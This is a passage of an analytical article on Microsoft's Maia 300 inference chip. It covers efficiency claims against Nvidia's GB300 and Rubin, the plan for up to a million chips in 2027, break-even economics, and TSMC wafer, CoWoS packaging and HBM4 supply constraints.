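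That points to Vera Rubin. In Nvidia's charts, Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell when the system maximises total output, and up to ten times as many when each user needs a fast reply. A threefold difference is within that range. But the two claims may also be based on different workloads. Microsoft could choose and tune the models behind its own Teams and Copilot features, which would make Maia 200 look better there than in a broader test.

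Maia 300's competitiveness in 2027 depends heavily on which Nvidia system the 40% claim uses as its baseline. If Maia 300 produces 40% more tokens per megawatt than Rubin, Microsoft will have a clear advantage wherever power is scarce. If the baseline is Blackwell, and Rubin produces twice as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, Maia 300 will produce 30% fewer than Rubin, the system it has to compete with.

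Practitioners questioned the efficiency claim soon after the announcement, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Nvidia, which uses the same kind of measure, calls performance per watt "a metric that can't be gamed" in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, though public test results give good reason to doubt that.

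SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark measures how a system's output changes with the speed each user gets. In a test with the MiniMax M2.5 and M2.7 models in FP8, each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system produced 8,398 tokens per second when users received 54 tokens per second, and 4,972 when users received 69 tokens per second. Output was therefore 69% higher at the slower speed, a larger difference than the 40% advantage Microsoft claims over its rivals.

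Comparing two systems at the same speed only partly solves the problem, because the ratio between them depends on the speed chosen. The GB300 produced 6.4 times as much output per chip as AMD's older MI300X at 54 tokens per second per user, but 4.8 times as much at 69. A company can therefore choose a speed that favours its own product and still report a true result. A useful claim would have to include the model, the number format, the lengths of the prompt and answer, and the speed per user.

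Power figures are ambiguous as well. Some include the building's cooling, and they may refer to either the maximum a system could draw or the amount it uses. Nvidia's GPUs often draw only about half of their rated power during decode. An operator that knows this can install more GPUs on the same power supply, so a comparison based on rated power could underestimate what a site full of GPUs can produce.

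An independent benchmark could settle much of the uncertainty about Maia 300's performance. SemiAnalysis has announced that it will add Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium3 to its InferenceX benchmark. Testing Maia 300 the same way would require Microsoft to give outsiders access to the chip.

### Nvidia's racks

Nvidia's GB300 system has 72 Blackwell GPUs in a rack that draws about 142 kilowatts. The next table compares it with a Maia 300 rack, whose peak speeds are estimates.

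| Measure | Maia 300 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 96 | 72 |
| Power | Up to 167 kilowatts | About 142 kilowatts |
| Power per accelerator, including the rest of the rack | 1.7 kilowatts | 2.0 kilowatts |
| HBM capacity | 27.6 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,728 terabytes per second | 576 terabytes per second |
| Memory bandwidth per kilowatt | 10.3 terabytes per second | 4.1 terabytes per second |
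| Peak FP8 speed per kilowatt | Up to 4.0 petaFLOPS | 2.5 petaFLOPS |
| Peak FP4 speed per kilowatt | Up to 7.9 petaFLOPS | 7.6 petaFLOPS |

The Maia rack draws more power than Nvidia's, but it has enough extra accelerators that a megawatt can supply about 575 Maia 300s, compared with 507 Nvidia GPUs. A Maia 300 system would therefore produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than a GB300 system if each Maia chip produced only about 23% more than each GPU. In the InferenceX test at 54 tokens per second per user, each Maia chip would have to produce about 10,400 tokens per second.

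A 40% gain per megawatt over GB300 seems achievable. For decode, it would even be modest, because Maia 300 has 2.25 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300 GPU and the same memory capacity. For prefill in FP4, the two racks have almost the same peak speed per kilowatt, and Nvidia's more mature software could put the GB300 ahead.

Vera Rubin is a much stronger competitor, and Nvidia was already selling it in volume in the quarter to October 2026. According to Deutscher, Rubin has the same 288 gigabytes of HBM4 as Maia 300, but Maia 300 has about 20% less bandwidth, which implies roughly 22 terabytes per second for Rubin. A rack with 72 Rubin GPUs would read almost 1,600 terabytes per second, slightly less than a rack with 96 Maia 300s.

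Whether Maia 300 or Rubin has more bandwidth per kilowatt depends on how much power the Rubin rack draws. At about 153 kilowatts, they would be equal. For Maia 300 to have a 40% advantage, the Rubin rack would have to draw about 214 kilowatts, about 50% more than a GB300 rack. Some increase is likely, because Rubin also does far more arithmetic. Nvidia gives its peak FP4 inference speed as 50 petaFLOPS, more than three times the estimate for Maia 300, so Rubin should be much faster at prefill.

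Nvidia has also begun to offer separate hardware for very fast replies. SemiAnalysis considers GPUs excellent at producing many tokens for many users but less suited to answering a single user as quickly as possible. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia presented Groq 3 LPX, an inference system, and its first third-party benchmark. Nvidia said a rack based on the system's LP30 chip was already in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Groq's earlier chips kept a model's weights in on-chip memory, which is much faster than HBM but holds far less. Microsoft intends Maia 300 for agents and quick chat replies, so the chip may have to compete with Groq 3 LPX as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

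## October to December 2026: the plan for more than a million chips, its users and its costs

When Microsoft unveiled Maia 300 on 12 October 2026, it also announced a much larger role for its own chips. Nvidia's GPUs still ran most of the Copilot software in August, but from 2027 Microsoft wants Maia to be the "primary AI inference system for Microsoft products and services", a phrase Slashdot quotes from Yahoo Finance. In a post on X, Nadella called the plan the company's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon", according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026).

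Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, wrote in a blog post that the company plans "multi-gigawatt deployments" starting in 2027. *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times, compares this to the output of several large nuclear reactors.

### Who gave the figure of a million

The number of chips comes from Reuters, which wrote that Microsoft "plans to deploy potentially more than a million of them next year" for its internal AI services. Reuters attributes the statement to Microsoft but doesn't name a speaker. Rani Borkar may have supplied the number, since Reuters interviewed her, but the remark it quotes from her is about efficiency. The reports in The Straits Times and Times of Oman mention gigawatts but no number of chips.

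The plan for more than a million chips is attributed to Microsoft, so it is stronger evidence of the company's intentions than the single unnamed source in August. "Them" must refer to Maia 300 chips, because the sentence is about the new chip. But Microsoft did not promise to reach a million, because the sentence includes the word "potentially".

A million Maia 300s would draw about 1.7 gigawatts, so the chip count and the "multi-gigawatt" plan are similar in size. They may cover different periods, because Microsoft said its multi-gigawatt deployments would start in 2027 but did not say when they would reach two gigawatts. Reuters also applies "multi-gigawatt" to Maia 300 alone, while InfoQ applies it to the whole Maia family.

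### From 300,000 to more than a million

The two figures most likely differ because Microsoft was aiming for a million chips all along, and 300,000 was the amount it was discussing with TSMC in August. The Information's source had already mentioned the larger number as a long-term goal. In October, Microsoft made that goal public and gave 2027 as the target year. Reuters doesn't mention an agreement with TSMC, so the figure is not evidence that Microsoft had secured the supply.

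It is still unclear whether the capacity for 300,000 chips would have been in addition to what Microsoft already held. Andrew Wall's reply in August suggested a larger programme, but he didn't say how much capacity Microsoft had for 2027.

The talks may also have progressed, but then TSMC would have more than tripled the amount under discussion within two months, even though it plans capacity at least two years ahead. This would be more plausible if the companies had already agreed on most of the volume by August and The Information's source had partial or outdated knowledge, but there is no direct evidence of that.

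Counting Maia 200 chips as well would explain very little of the gap between the August and October figures. Filling it would take about 700,000 Maia 200s, and Microsoft had made only tens of thousands by August. Counting them would also contradict Reuters' wording. The August figure was for delivery and the October figure for deployment, but that doesn't explain the gap either. Chips are deployed after they are delivered, so the October figure should, if anything, be lower.

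The schedule is another reason to treat a million as the upper end of the plan. McCallion (2026) writes in *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* that Maia 300 will go into production in 2027. Times of Oman refers to "production deployments", which would mean live use in data centres. If TSMC started the main production run only in January, wafer processing and packaging would take until about May. Microsoft would then have to install a million chips in seven months, or about 50 racks a day. An earlier start at TSMC would make the target easier to reach.

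### Copilot, GitHub and Foundry

Maia 300 will probably go first to the services that already use Maia 200 or soon will. By October, Maia 200 was running OpenAI's models, Microsoft's MAI models and open-source models, and Microsoft 365 Copilot was using it for live requests. McCallion reports that Guthrie said GitHub Copilot and Foundry would follow by the end of 2026.

In July, two American data centres were using Maia 200. In October, Microsoft said the chip was in the US, Europe and Australia, but it still didn't say how many it had installed or what share of Copilot's workload they handled.

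Foundry was behind the original schedule, because Microsoft had named it as a user at Maia 200's launch in January. Reuters writes that the chip already runs OpenAI models "delivered on" Azure, which sounds like Foundry but could refer to models inside Microsoft's own products. Foundry matters because it would let other companies use Maia without adapting any code, since they would pay for a model's output and Microsoft could choose the chip.

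Microsoft will need a lot of such work to keep a million chips busy. On the assumptions used earlier for Llama 3 70B, one Maia 300 can generate up to 11,800 tokens per second while giving each user at least 75. At that rate, a million chips would generate about a quadrillion tokens a day, or a billion each. Copilot had 30 million paid seats by Microsoft's July report (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Divided equally among those subscribers, the chips' output would be about 34 million tokens per person per day.

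Real use would be far less efficient. If Copilot's models were 20 times as demanding as Llama 3 70B, and prefill, quiet hours and faults left the chips only a third of their time for writing answers, each subscriber could still have about 570,000 tokens a day, the equivalent of several hundred long answers. Few people read that much, but an agent working continuously at 75 tokens per second would use it up in about two hours.

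Microsoft's plan therefore makes most sense if agents become a large part of Copilot, or if Foundry and GitHub Copilot supply much of the demand. Nadella said in October that the number of people using Microsoft 365 Copilot had risen 50% in a quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). The number of customers using Copilot credits and paying by usage grew faster, by more than 75%, Herrera reports. Agents would tend to increase this usage-based demand.

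### Anthropic's contracts and the Ignite conference

Anthropic, the outside customer that Microsoft most clearly hoped to win, greatly increased its spending with Microsoft in the autumn, but the available reports don't connect the money to Maia. Its stock-market prospectus, published in late October, disclosed a commitment to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033. On 12 November, ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026) cited a report by The Information that a later filing disclosed a further $4.3 billion.

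If the new amount comes on top of the old one, the total is $49.2 billion. That is less than half of what Anthropic had committed to Google ($121.3 billion), SpaceX ($120.5 billion) or Amazon ($110 billion).

Neither Herrera nor ServerNews says which chips the contracts cover. Techzine's *Anthropic wants to run Claude models on Microsofts Maia chip* reported in May that Microsoft had given Anthropic additional Nvidia servers and was building new clusters for it, so at least some of the earlier capacity used Nvidia chips. The contracts run until 2033, so Microsoft could conceivably use Maia for some of the later capacity if the terms allow it and Anthropic adapts Claude to the chip.

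The $44.9 billion comes to about $6.8 billion a year. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per accelerator, that would rent about 390,000 accelerators around the clock. A contract of that size could use more than the 300,000 Maia chips under discussion in August. It would also protect Microsoft from the cost of idle chips, because Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

Microsoft has another reason to want Claude to run on Maia. According to Techzine, Copilot uses Claude models in an arrangement worth at least $500 million. As long as Claude doesn't run on Maia, that part of Copilot needs other hardware, which makes it harder for Maia to become the main system even for Microsoft's own products.

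Microsoft presented Maia 300 again at Ignite, its annual conference for business customers. *Ignite 2026* (Kishan, 2026), Microsoft's post about the computing products at the event, repeats the October performance claims but names no customer for the chip. It names five customers, Amadeus, Databricks, InMobi, OpenAI and Snowflake, for Cobalt 200, Microsoft's newest general-purpose processor. Customers could already rent Cobalt 200 in 14 regions, and Microsoft expected to reach 23 by the end of the year. If an outside company had had a working service on Maia, the post would have been an obvious place to name it.

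### How many chips it takes to recover the design cost

Designing a chip costs roughly the same whether Microsoft makes ten thousand or a million of them. To find the number at which the design pays for itself, divide that fixed cost by the saving per chip:

break-even volume = F / (G − C)

F is the cost of the design, C is the cost of buying and running one Maia chip over its life, and G is the cost of doing the same work on GPUs.

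Microsoft hasn't published its costs, so these figures are illustrative. If Maia 200 costs $1 billion to design, each chip costs $33,000, and the same performance from other hardware costs $43,000, then each chip saves $10,000 and Microsoft recovers the design cost after 100,000 chips. The ratio of the two hardware costs is about 1.3, which matches Microsoft's claim that Maia 200 delivers 30% better performance per dollar.

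On these numbers, 50,000 Maia 200s would recover only half their design cost. 300,000 Maia 300s would save $3 billion, or $2 billion after the design cost, and a million would save $9 billion after it. If Microsoft's 30% claim already includes development costs, the saving per chip before those costs would be larger and the break-even volume lower.

The example assumes that every chip does all the work Microsoft planned for it. Microsoft pays for a chip even if it sits idle, so if the chips do only a share u of the planned work, the saving per chip falls to u × G − C. This formula slightly understates the saving, because an idle chip uses less electricity. The table also shows the effect of spending another $500 million on software, for example to write kernels and move models to the chip.

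| Share of planned work done | Saving per chip | Break-even volume with a fixed cost of $1 billion | With $500 million more for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 90% | $5,700 | 175,000 | 263,000 |
| 80% | $1,400 | 714,000 | 1.07 million |
| 75% | Loss of $750 | Never | Never |

Idle time is a bigger financial risk than a large software bill. The additional $500 million for software raises the break-even volume by half, but a fall in use from 100% to 80% raises it sevenfold. Below about 77% use, each additional chip adds to the loss, so making a million chips would lose more money than making 300,000.

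Poor software can add to engineering costs and slow the chips. A chip that is always busy but runs at 90% of its planned speed does the same work as one that runs at its planned speed but is idle 10% of the time. Microsoft might therefore save money by spending more on software, if that brought the chips closer to their planned speed.

Both GPUs and Maia chips can stand idle. Microsoft can rent GPUs to almost any AI company, but the use of Maia chips depends on the models Microsoft has adapted to them, a problem Nadella raised in 2025.

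Cheaper GPUs would also weaken the case for Maia. If the cost of doing the work on GPUs fell by 10%, the saving per Maia chip would drop to $5,700, the same as when Maia does only 90% of its planned work. Nvidia has a large enough margin to cut prices, but little reason to do so while its chips are scarce. A 10% discount on $50 billion of GPUs would save Microsoft $5 billion, five times the assumed design cost of Maia. If having its own chip helped Microsoft negotiate such a discount, Maia could pay for itself even at a volume below break-even.

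The calculation also treats Maia as a replacement for GPUs that Microsoft could otherwise buy. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Amy Hood said in October. If Microsoft can't get enough GPUs, each extra Maia chip brings in revenue the company would otherwise lose, which could be worth much more than $10,000. But if electricity is the scarce resource, Maia takes power that a GPU could have used, and its value depends on which chip produces more per megawatt. Microsoft claims a 40% advantage on that measure over unnamed rivals.

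### Capital spending and continued GPU purchases

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital equipment and buildings in the quarter to September 2026, up from $34.9 billion a year earlier. It had forecast more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Hood attributed the shortfall partly to delays in capacity that Microsoft expected from other companies. She predicted spending of more than $50 billion for the following quarter and about $170 billion for calendar 2026, down from Microsoft's earlier forecast of more than $175 billion.

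At an illustrative $33,000 each, a million Maia chips would cost $33 billion, about a fifth of Microsoft's capital spending in 2026. That is an upper estimate, because the $33,000 also includes electricity and other running costs. At the same rate, 300,000 chips would cost about $10 billion, or 6% of that spending. Microsoft can afford either, and Hood expects the company's free cash flow to stay positive in the financial year to June 2027.

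Finding room for the chips could be harder. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity per quarter in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a million Maia 300s would take up more than 40% of the capacity it adds in 2027. The late deliveries Hood mentioned could delay both Maia and GPUs if they concern buildings that Microsoft leases for its own equipment, but may have little effect on Maia if they concern GPU capacity that Microsoft rents from smaller cloud companies.

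Microsoft could buy a million Maia chips and still have a large budget for other companies' processors. About half of its capital spending in the quarter to September 2025 went on GPUs and ordinary processors, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). If that share held for the $170 billion for 2026, Microsoft would spend about $85 billion a year on them. Subtracting $33 billion for Maia would leave $52 billion, and total spending may well grow in 2027.

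Microsoft needs GPUs for work that Maia isn't meant to do, mainly training large models, and for Azure customers who ask for them. In October, it said it would continue to use innovations from the wider technology industry, Times of Oman reports. Nadella had already promised in January to keep buying from Nvidia and AMD. McCallion writes that Microsoft is leaving Nvidia's ecosystem only "for some of its AI systems", though the article's headline is about weaning off Nvidia.

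Nvidia would lose a noticeable but modest share of its revenue. If each of a million Maia chips replaced $43,000 of spending on Nvidia's GPUs, the total would be $43 billion, or about 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the rate of the October quarter. The loss would be smaller than that because part of the $43,000 is for electricity and other running costs, and because Nvidia could sell many of the GPUs to other customers while supply remains short.

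Microsoft's experience with CPUs also suggests that it will use Maia alongside GPUs for a long time. At Ignite, Microsoft presented new Azure machines with AMD and Intel processors while it was expanding its own Cobalt 200 to more regions.

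## What the 2027 chips require from TSMC and the memory makers

A million Maia 300s would fit within Microsoft's budget, but TSMC and the memory makers would have to produce the parts. The chips need processor wafers, packaging capacity and eight stacks of HBM4 each. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD also want all three.

The table shows what Microsoft would need for the 300,000 chips under discussion in August and for the million it may deploy in 2027. The figures for racks, rack power and memory follow from the specifications Peddie reports. The others depend on assumptions about chiplet size and data centre efficiency.

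| Requirement | 300,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of 96 chips | 3,125 | About 10,400 |
| Power for the racks | 520 megawatts | 1.7 gigawatts |
| Power for the whole site (assumed 20% more) | 630 megawatts | 2.1 gigawatts |
| HBM4 stacks | 2.4 million | 8 million |
| 2-nanometre wafers (estimate) | 8,000 | 27,000 |
| 3-nanometre wafers (estimate) | 2,300 | 7,800 |
| Packaging wafers (estimate) | 19,000 | 64,000 |

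The 167 kilowatts per rack covers the accelerators, host processors, switches and cooling inside the rack, but not the building's cooling plant, losses in converting grid power, the switches that join racks together, or any separate servers and storage. If these add 20%, a million chips would need slightly more than two gigawatts, enough on their own to account for Microsoft's "multi-gigawatt" plan.

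### Processor wafers

The number of chips that fit on a wafer is roughly

N = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter (300 mm) and S is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips at the edge.

Some of the complete chips will have defects. If defects occur at random, the share without any is e^(−D × S), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and S is the chip's area. The next table uses three assumed sizes and an assumed 0.09 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, the yield is 70% for a 400 mm² chip. Maia 300 has four computing chiplets, so 300,000 chips need 1.2 million of them.

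| Size of each computing chiplet | Complete chiplets per wafer | Without defects | Wafers for 300,000 chips | Wafers for 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm² | 306 | 256 | 4,700 | 15,600 |
| 300 mm² | 197 | 150 | 8,000 | 27,000 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 100 | 12,000 | 40,000 |

The middle case assumes 1,200 mm² of computing silicon in each Maia 300, about one and a half times the area of Maia 200's whole processor. That seems reasonable, since Microsoft turned to chiplets to exceed the size limit for a single chip. If Microsoft again includes spare computing units, it can use some chiplets with defects and will need fewer wafers.

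自由時報 reports that the remaining chiplets use a cheaper 3-nanometre process. Microsoft therefore needs a share of two TSMC production lines. Two input-output chiplets of 200 mm² each would add 2,300 wafers for 300,000 chips and 7,800 for a million, and the small power-management chiplet would add few more.

TSMC's revenue gives a rough estimate of the 2-nanometre supply. The company's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 2-nanometre chips brought in 8% of its wafer revenue, according to the transcript of its October earnings call published by 张 in *台积电法说会*. Even if all of TSMC's revenue came from wafers, the 2-nanometre share would be $3.7 billion. At an assumed price of $30,000 a wafer, that equals up to 125,000 wafers a quarter, or half a million a year at that rate.

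TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the same call that annual capacity for the 2-nanometre family would more than double in 2027, which suggests about a million wafers. That estimate could easily be wrong by half, but a million Maia 300s would still need only a few per cent of them. TSMC has been making 2-nanometre chips in volume since late 2025, with what Wei called good yields, so Microsoft isn't relying on an untried process.

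The 3-nanometre lines are more crowded, although Maia 300 needs little of their capacity. TSMC is expected to produce 180,000 wafers a month on them in late 2026, a rate of about 2.2 million a year. UBS expects cloud AI chips to make up 72% of demand for these wafers in 2027, up from 35% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*. UBS also expects Nvidia's share of the capacity to rise from 10% to 30% and Apple's to fall from 38% to 14%, with the lines running at about 109% of nominal capacity.

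Microsoft avoids much of this competition by using TSMC's 2-nanometre process for the computing chiplets. Chang (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts*, calls Microsoft an early adopter of the process. But phone makers also want 2-nanometre chips, and Apple's shrinking share at 3 nanometres may mean it is moving much of its production to 2 nanometres.

### Packaging wafers

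In CoWoS packaging, TSMC places the processor chiplets and memory on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that connects them. TSMC makes many interposers on one wafer, so the industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers too. Maia 100 used CoWoS, and this calculation assumes Maia 300 does as well.

The package has to hold about 1,200 mm² of computing chiplets, 400 mm² of input-output chiplets and eight memory stacks. If each stack covers 140 mm², the parts total 2,720 mm², and gaps between them would bring the interposer to about 3,000 mm². The formula above gives 11 interposers per wafer, but it overstates the loss at the wafer's edge for pieces this large. If each interposer measures 50 by 60 mm, 16 can fit on a wafer.

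华尔街见闻 puts the yield of TSMC's largest current packages above 98%. At that yield, Microsoft would need about 19,000 packaging wafers for 300,000 chips and 64,000 for a million. For comparison, the article links MediaTek's 180,000 packaging wafers for 2027 mainly to 3.6 million of Google's TPU 8t chips, or about 20 chips per wafer. Maia 300 would therefore need somewhat more packaging per chip than that TPU.

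Morgan Stanley's forecast, which the same article reports, divides demand for CoWoS and similar packaging as follows:

| Customer | Wafers in 2026 | Wafers in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 1.2 million |
| AMD | 130,000 | 530,000 |
| Broadcom | 300,000 | 484,000 |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 180,000 |
| Amazon's chips, through Annapurna and Alchip | 88,000 | 126,000 |
| Marvell | 17,000 | 64,000 |
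| GUC | 14,000 | 60,000 |
| Total, with smaller customers | 1.38 million | 2.68 million |

Broadcom's total includes Google TPUs and network chips. Nvidia's share falls from 56% to about 45%, although its volume grows by more than half.

The forecast does not list Microsoft by name. The listed customers account for almost the entire total, so Maia must be either counted under a design company or left out. Marvell is one candidate, because it has worked with Microsoft on Maia. Its 64,000 wafers would be just enough for a million Maia 300s, but the article links Marvell's growth to other products, including network chips. Another candidate is GUC, a Taiwanese firm that designs custom chips for other companies. The forecast therefore leaves room for 300,000 Maia chips but offers little support for a million.

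*TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 a month during 2027. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 a month over 2027, TSMC can package almost 2 million wafers that year. A million Maia 300s would use 3.2% of those wafers.

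One forecast in 华尔街见闻 puts the 2027 shortage at about 700,000 wafers, which is also the difference between Morgan Stanley's demand figure and 2 million. But Morgan Stanley's total includes work that other packaging companies will do, such as packaging most of AMD's server processors. UBS expects the whole industry's capacity to grow from 160,000 to 250,000 wafers a month during 2027, which would allow about 2.5 million over the year, almost the same as its estimate of demand. Customers who can use other packaging companies may therefore find enough capacity, while those who depend on TSMC still face a shortage.

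### HBM4

Microsoft would need 2.4 million HBM4 stacks for 300,000 Maia chips, or 8 million stacks for a million chips. A 36-gigabyte stack usually contains twelve 3-gigabyte memory chips on top of a base chip, so 8 million stacks contain 96 million memory chips. If each memory chip measures 140 mm² and 60% are usable after production and stacking, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would have to process about 360,000 wafers. That is 13 times the number of 2-nanometre wafers in the middle case, though memory wafers are much cheaper.

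Microsoft's 8 million stacks would equal 9% to 14% of Nvidia's needs if Nvidia sold 7 to 11 million Rubin GPUs a year, the estimated rate of its GPU sales in the October 2026 quarter. Each Rubin has the same 288 gigabytes of HBM4 as Maia 300, or eight stacks of this size, so Nvidia would need 56 to 88 million stacks. The 2.4 million stacks for 300,000 Maia chips would equal 3% to 4% of that. Nvidia's growing use of packaging suggests that its memory needs will also rise in 2027, which would make Microsoft's order smaller by comparison.

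The three memory makers also supply AMD, Google and Amazon. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027. A million Maia 300s would be almost 4% of them. Not all the other accelerators will use HBM4, so Microsoft's share of HBM4 would probably be higher.

A reservation at TSMC would be of little use without memory, because TSMC can't finish a package until the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks arrive. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) warns that an HBM shortage could delay deliveries however much CoWoS packaging capacity TSMC builds. Nvidia has an advantage in securing supply because it has already promised its suppliers $390 billion.

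### The tightest limit

The next table compares Microsoft's needs with the estimated supply in 2027. The HBM4 row instead compares them with Nvidia's needs alone, so its percentages are higher than Microsoft's share of the total supply would be.

| Resource | Comparison | 300,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometre wafers | TSMC's output of about 1 million | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 3-nanometre wafers | TSMC's output of about 2.2 million | 0.1% | 0.4% |
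| CoWoS wafers | TSMC's output of about 2 million | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| HBM4 stacks | Nvidia's needs of 56 to 88 million | 3–4% | 9–14% |

Microsoft could probably get enough manufacturing capacity and memory for 300,000 chips if it reserved its share early. For a million, packaging looks like the tightest limit. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) describes TSMC's CoWoS lines as sold out through 2027. Wei called the capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Microsoft may hold some of the reservations, so a million Maia chips is still possible, but adding hundreds of thousands of chips late would be hard.

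The schedule makes the packaging limit tighter, because TSMC has to package most of the chips by about September 2027 for Microsoft to install them before the end of the year. If growth is steady, TSMC can package about 1.4 million wafers in the first nine months of 2027, and a million Maia 300s would take 4.5% of them. New equipment would not help much. Chen reports delivery times of at least seven to nine months, so machines ordered in December 2026 would arrive between July and September at the earliest.

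HBM4 is a close second and could be the tighter limit if Microsoft has no long-term contracts for it. The 2-nanometre wafers are less likely to prevent Microsoft from getting a million chips, because it needs a small share of a fast-growing supply. But no other company can make the same chiplets without a redesign, so Microsoft has no quick substitute if TSMC's output falls short.

Electricity is a separate limit that depends more on Microsoft's own sites than on its suppliers. In January, TSMC described its wafers, not power, as the bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, though TSMC has an interest in emphasising the shortage of its own product. For Microsoft, power could matter as much as wafer supply, because a million Maia 300s would use a large part of the data-centre capacity it adds in 2027.

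### How TSMC divides its output

TSMC compares its customers' forecasts with its own view of the market before it decides how much to build. Wei said in October that TSMC had also sent teams to check progress on construction and power supplies at American data centres. He said the results were good so far and that he considered the cloud companies well prepared. The checks help TSMC avoid building factories for chips that customers couldn't install.

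TSMC still cannot meet the demand. Wei said the gap between supply and demand remained large, and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and getting more wafers out of existing factories. These measures add capacity sooner than new factories, the first of which will start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan in the first half of 2027.

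Customers' shares of TSMC's capacity can change within a year. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that TSMC was adjusting its allocations as big customers changed their orders. Nvidia and Apple still dominated, but Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had received more 3-nanometre capacity after sending TSMC more finished AI chip designs. A similar shift could explain part of the difference between Microsoft's August and October figures, but no one has reported that TSMC made one for Maia.

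TSMC also gives AI accelerators priority on its CoWoS packaging lines, which are full, and makers of server processors are moving their orders to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). This priority helps Maia compete for capacity with server processors, but not with Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs.

Scarcity also gives TSMC power over prices. Supply-chain sources told Chen (2026) that the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly (*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*). This could include a 20% increase in the price of CoWoS packaging, which TSMC is reportedly considering (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). A higher packaging price would raise the cost of Nvidia's GPUs as well as Maia chips, so it wouldn't necessarily weaken Microsoft's case for its own chip.

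### Microsoft's bargaining position

Microsoft is a small direct customer of TSMC. The 2-nanometre wafers for a million chips, 27,000 of them at an assumed $30,000 each, would bring TSMC about $800 million. TSMC expects revenue of around $53 billion in the last quarter of 2026, so the order would be about 0.4% of its annual revenue at that rate. The 3-nanometre wafers and packaging would add to this, but Microsoft would still be a far smaller customer than Nvidia or Apple.

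Microsoft's indirect business with TSMC is much larger. It buys huge numbers of Nvidia and AMD processors, which TSMC also makes, and TSMC wants to understand its building plans, as it does those of other cloud companies. Microsoft can show that it has buildings, power and work for the chips. TSMC may also like having more large customers because that makes it less dependent on Nvidia's product cycle. But TSMC sells almost everything it can make, so it has little commercial reason to give Microsoft another company's share of capacity.

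Microsoft can help secure its supply by investing early in its suppliers' capacity. AMD and Nvidia have each invested in expanding their suppliers' capacity for substrates, packaging and testing, according to *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026). Substrates are the boards at the bottom of the package, and a shortage of them can stop production even when there are enough interposers. Microsoft could afford similar investments, but it would have to make them well before it needed the chips, when it was less certain how many it could use.

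Choosing a new process early can also help, because the manufacturer wants customers to fill its new lines. At 2 nanometres this advantage is probably small, since phone and AI companies already want more than TSMC can supply. DIGITIMES's *《路克相談室》EP65文字精華* (2026) described Maia 300 in October as early to the process but limited in volume. That seems hard to reconcile with a plan for a million chips, though "limited" could mean small compared with Apple's or Nvidia's volumes.

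台灣產經新聞網 predicted in August that Taiwanese packaging and testing companies such as ASE and KYEC would receive new orders from Microsoft and related customers in late 2026 or early 2027, but it did not report an allocation. The Information's account of talks over more than 300,000 chips remains the most specific information about Microsoft's share of TSMC's output.

### Packaging outside TSMC

Microsoft could have TSMC make the wafers and another company package them. DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million high-end accelerators for 2027 and expects TSMC to package 85.8% of them. The other 3.7 million would be more than three times Microsoft's million, so outside packaging is already a practical option for some designs.

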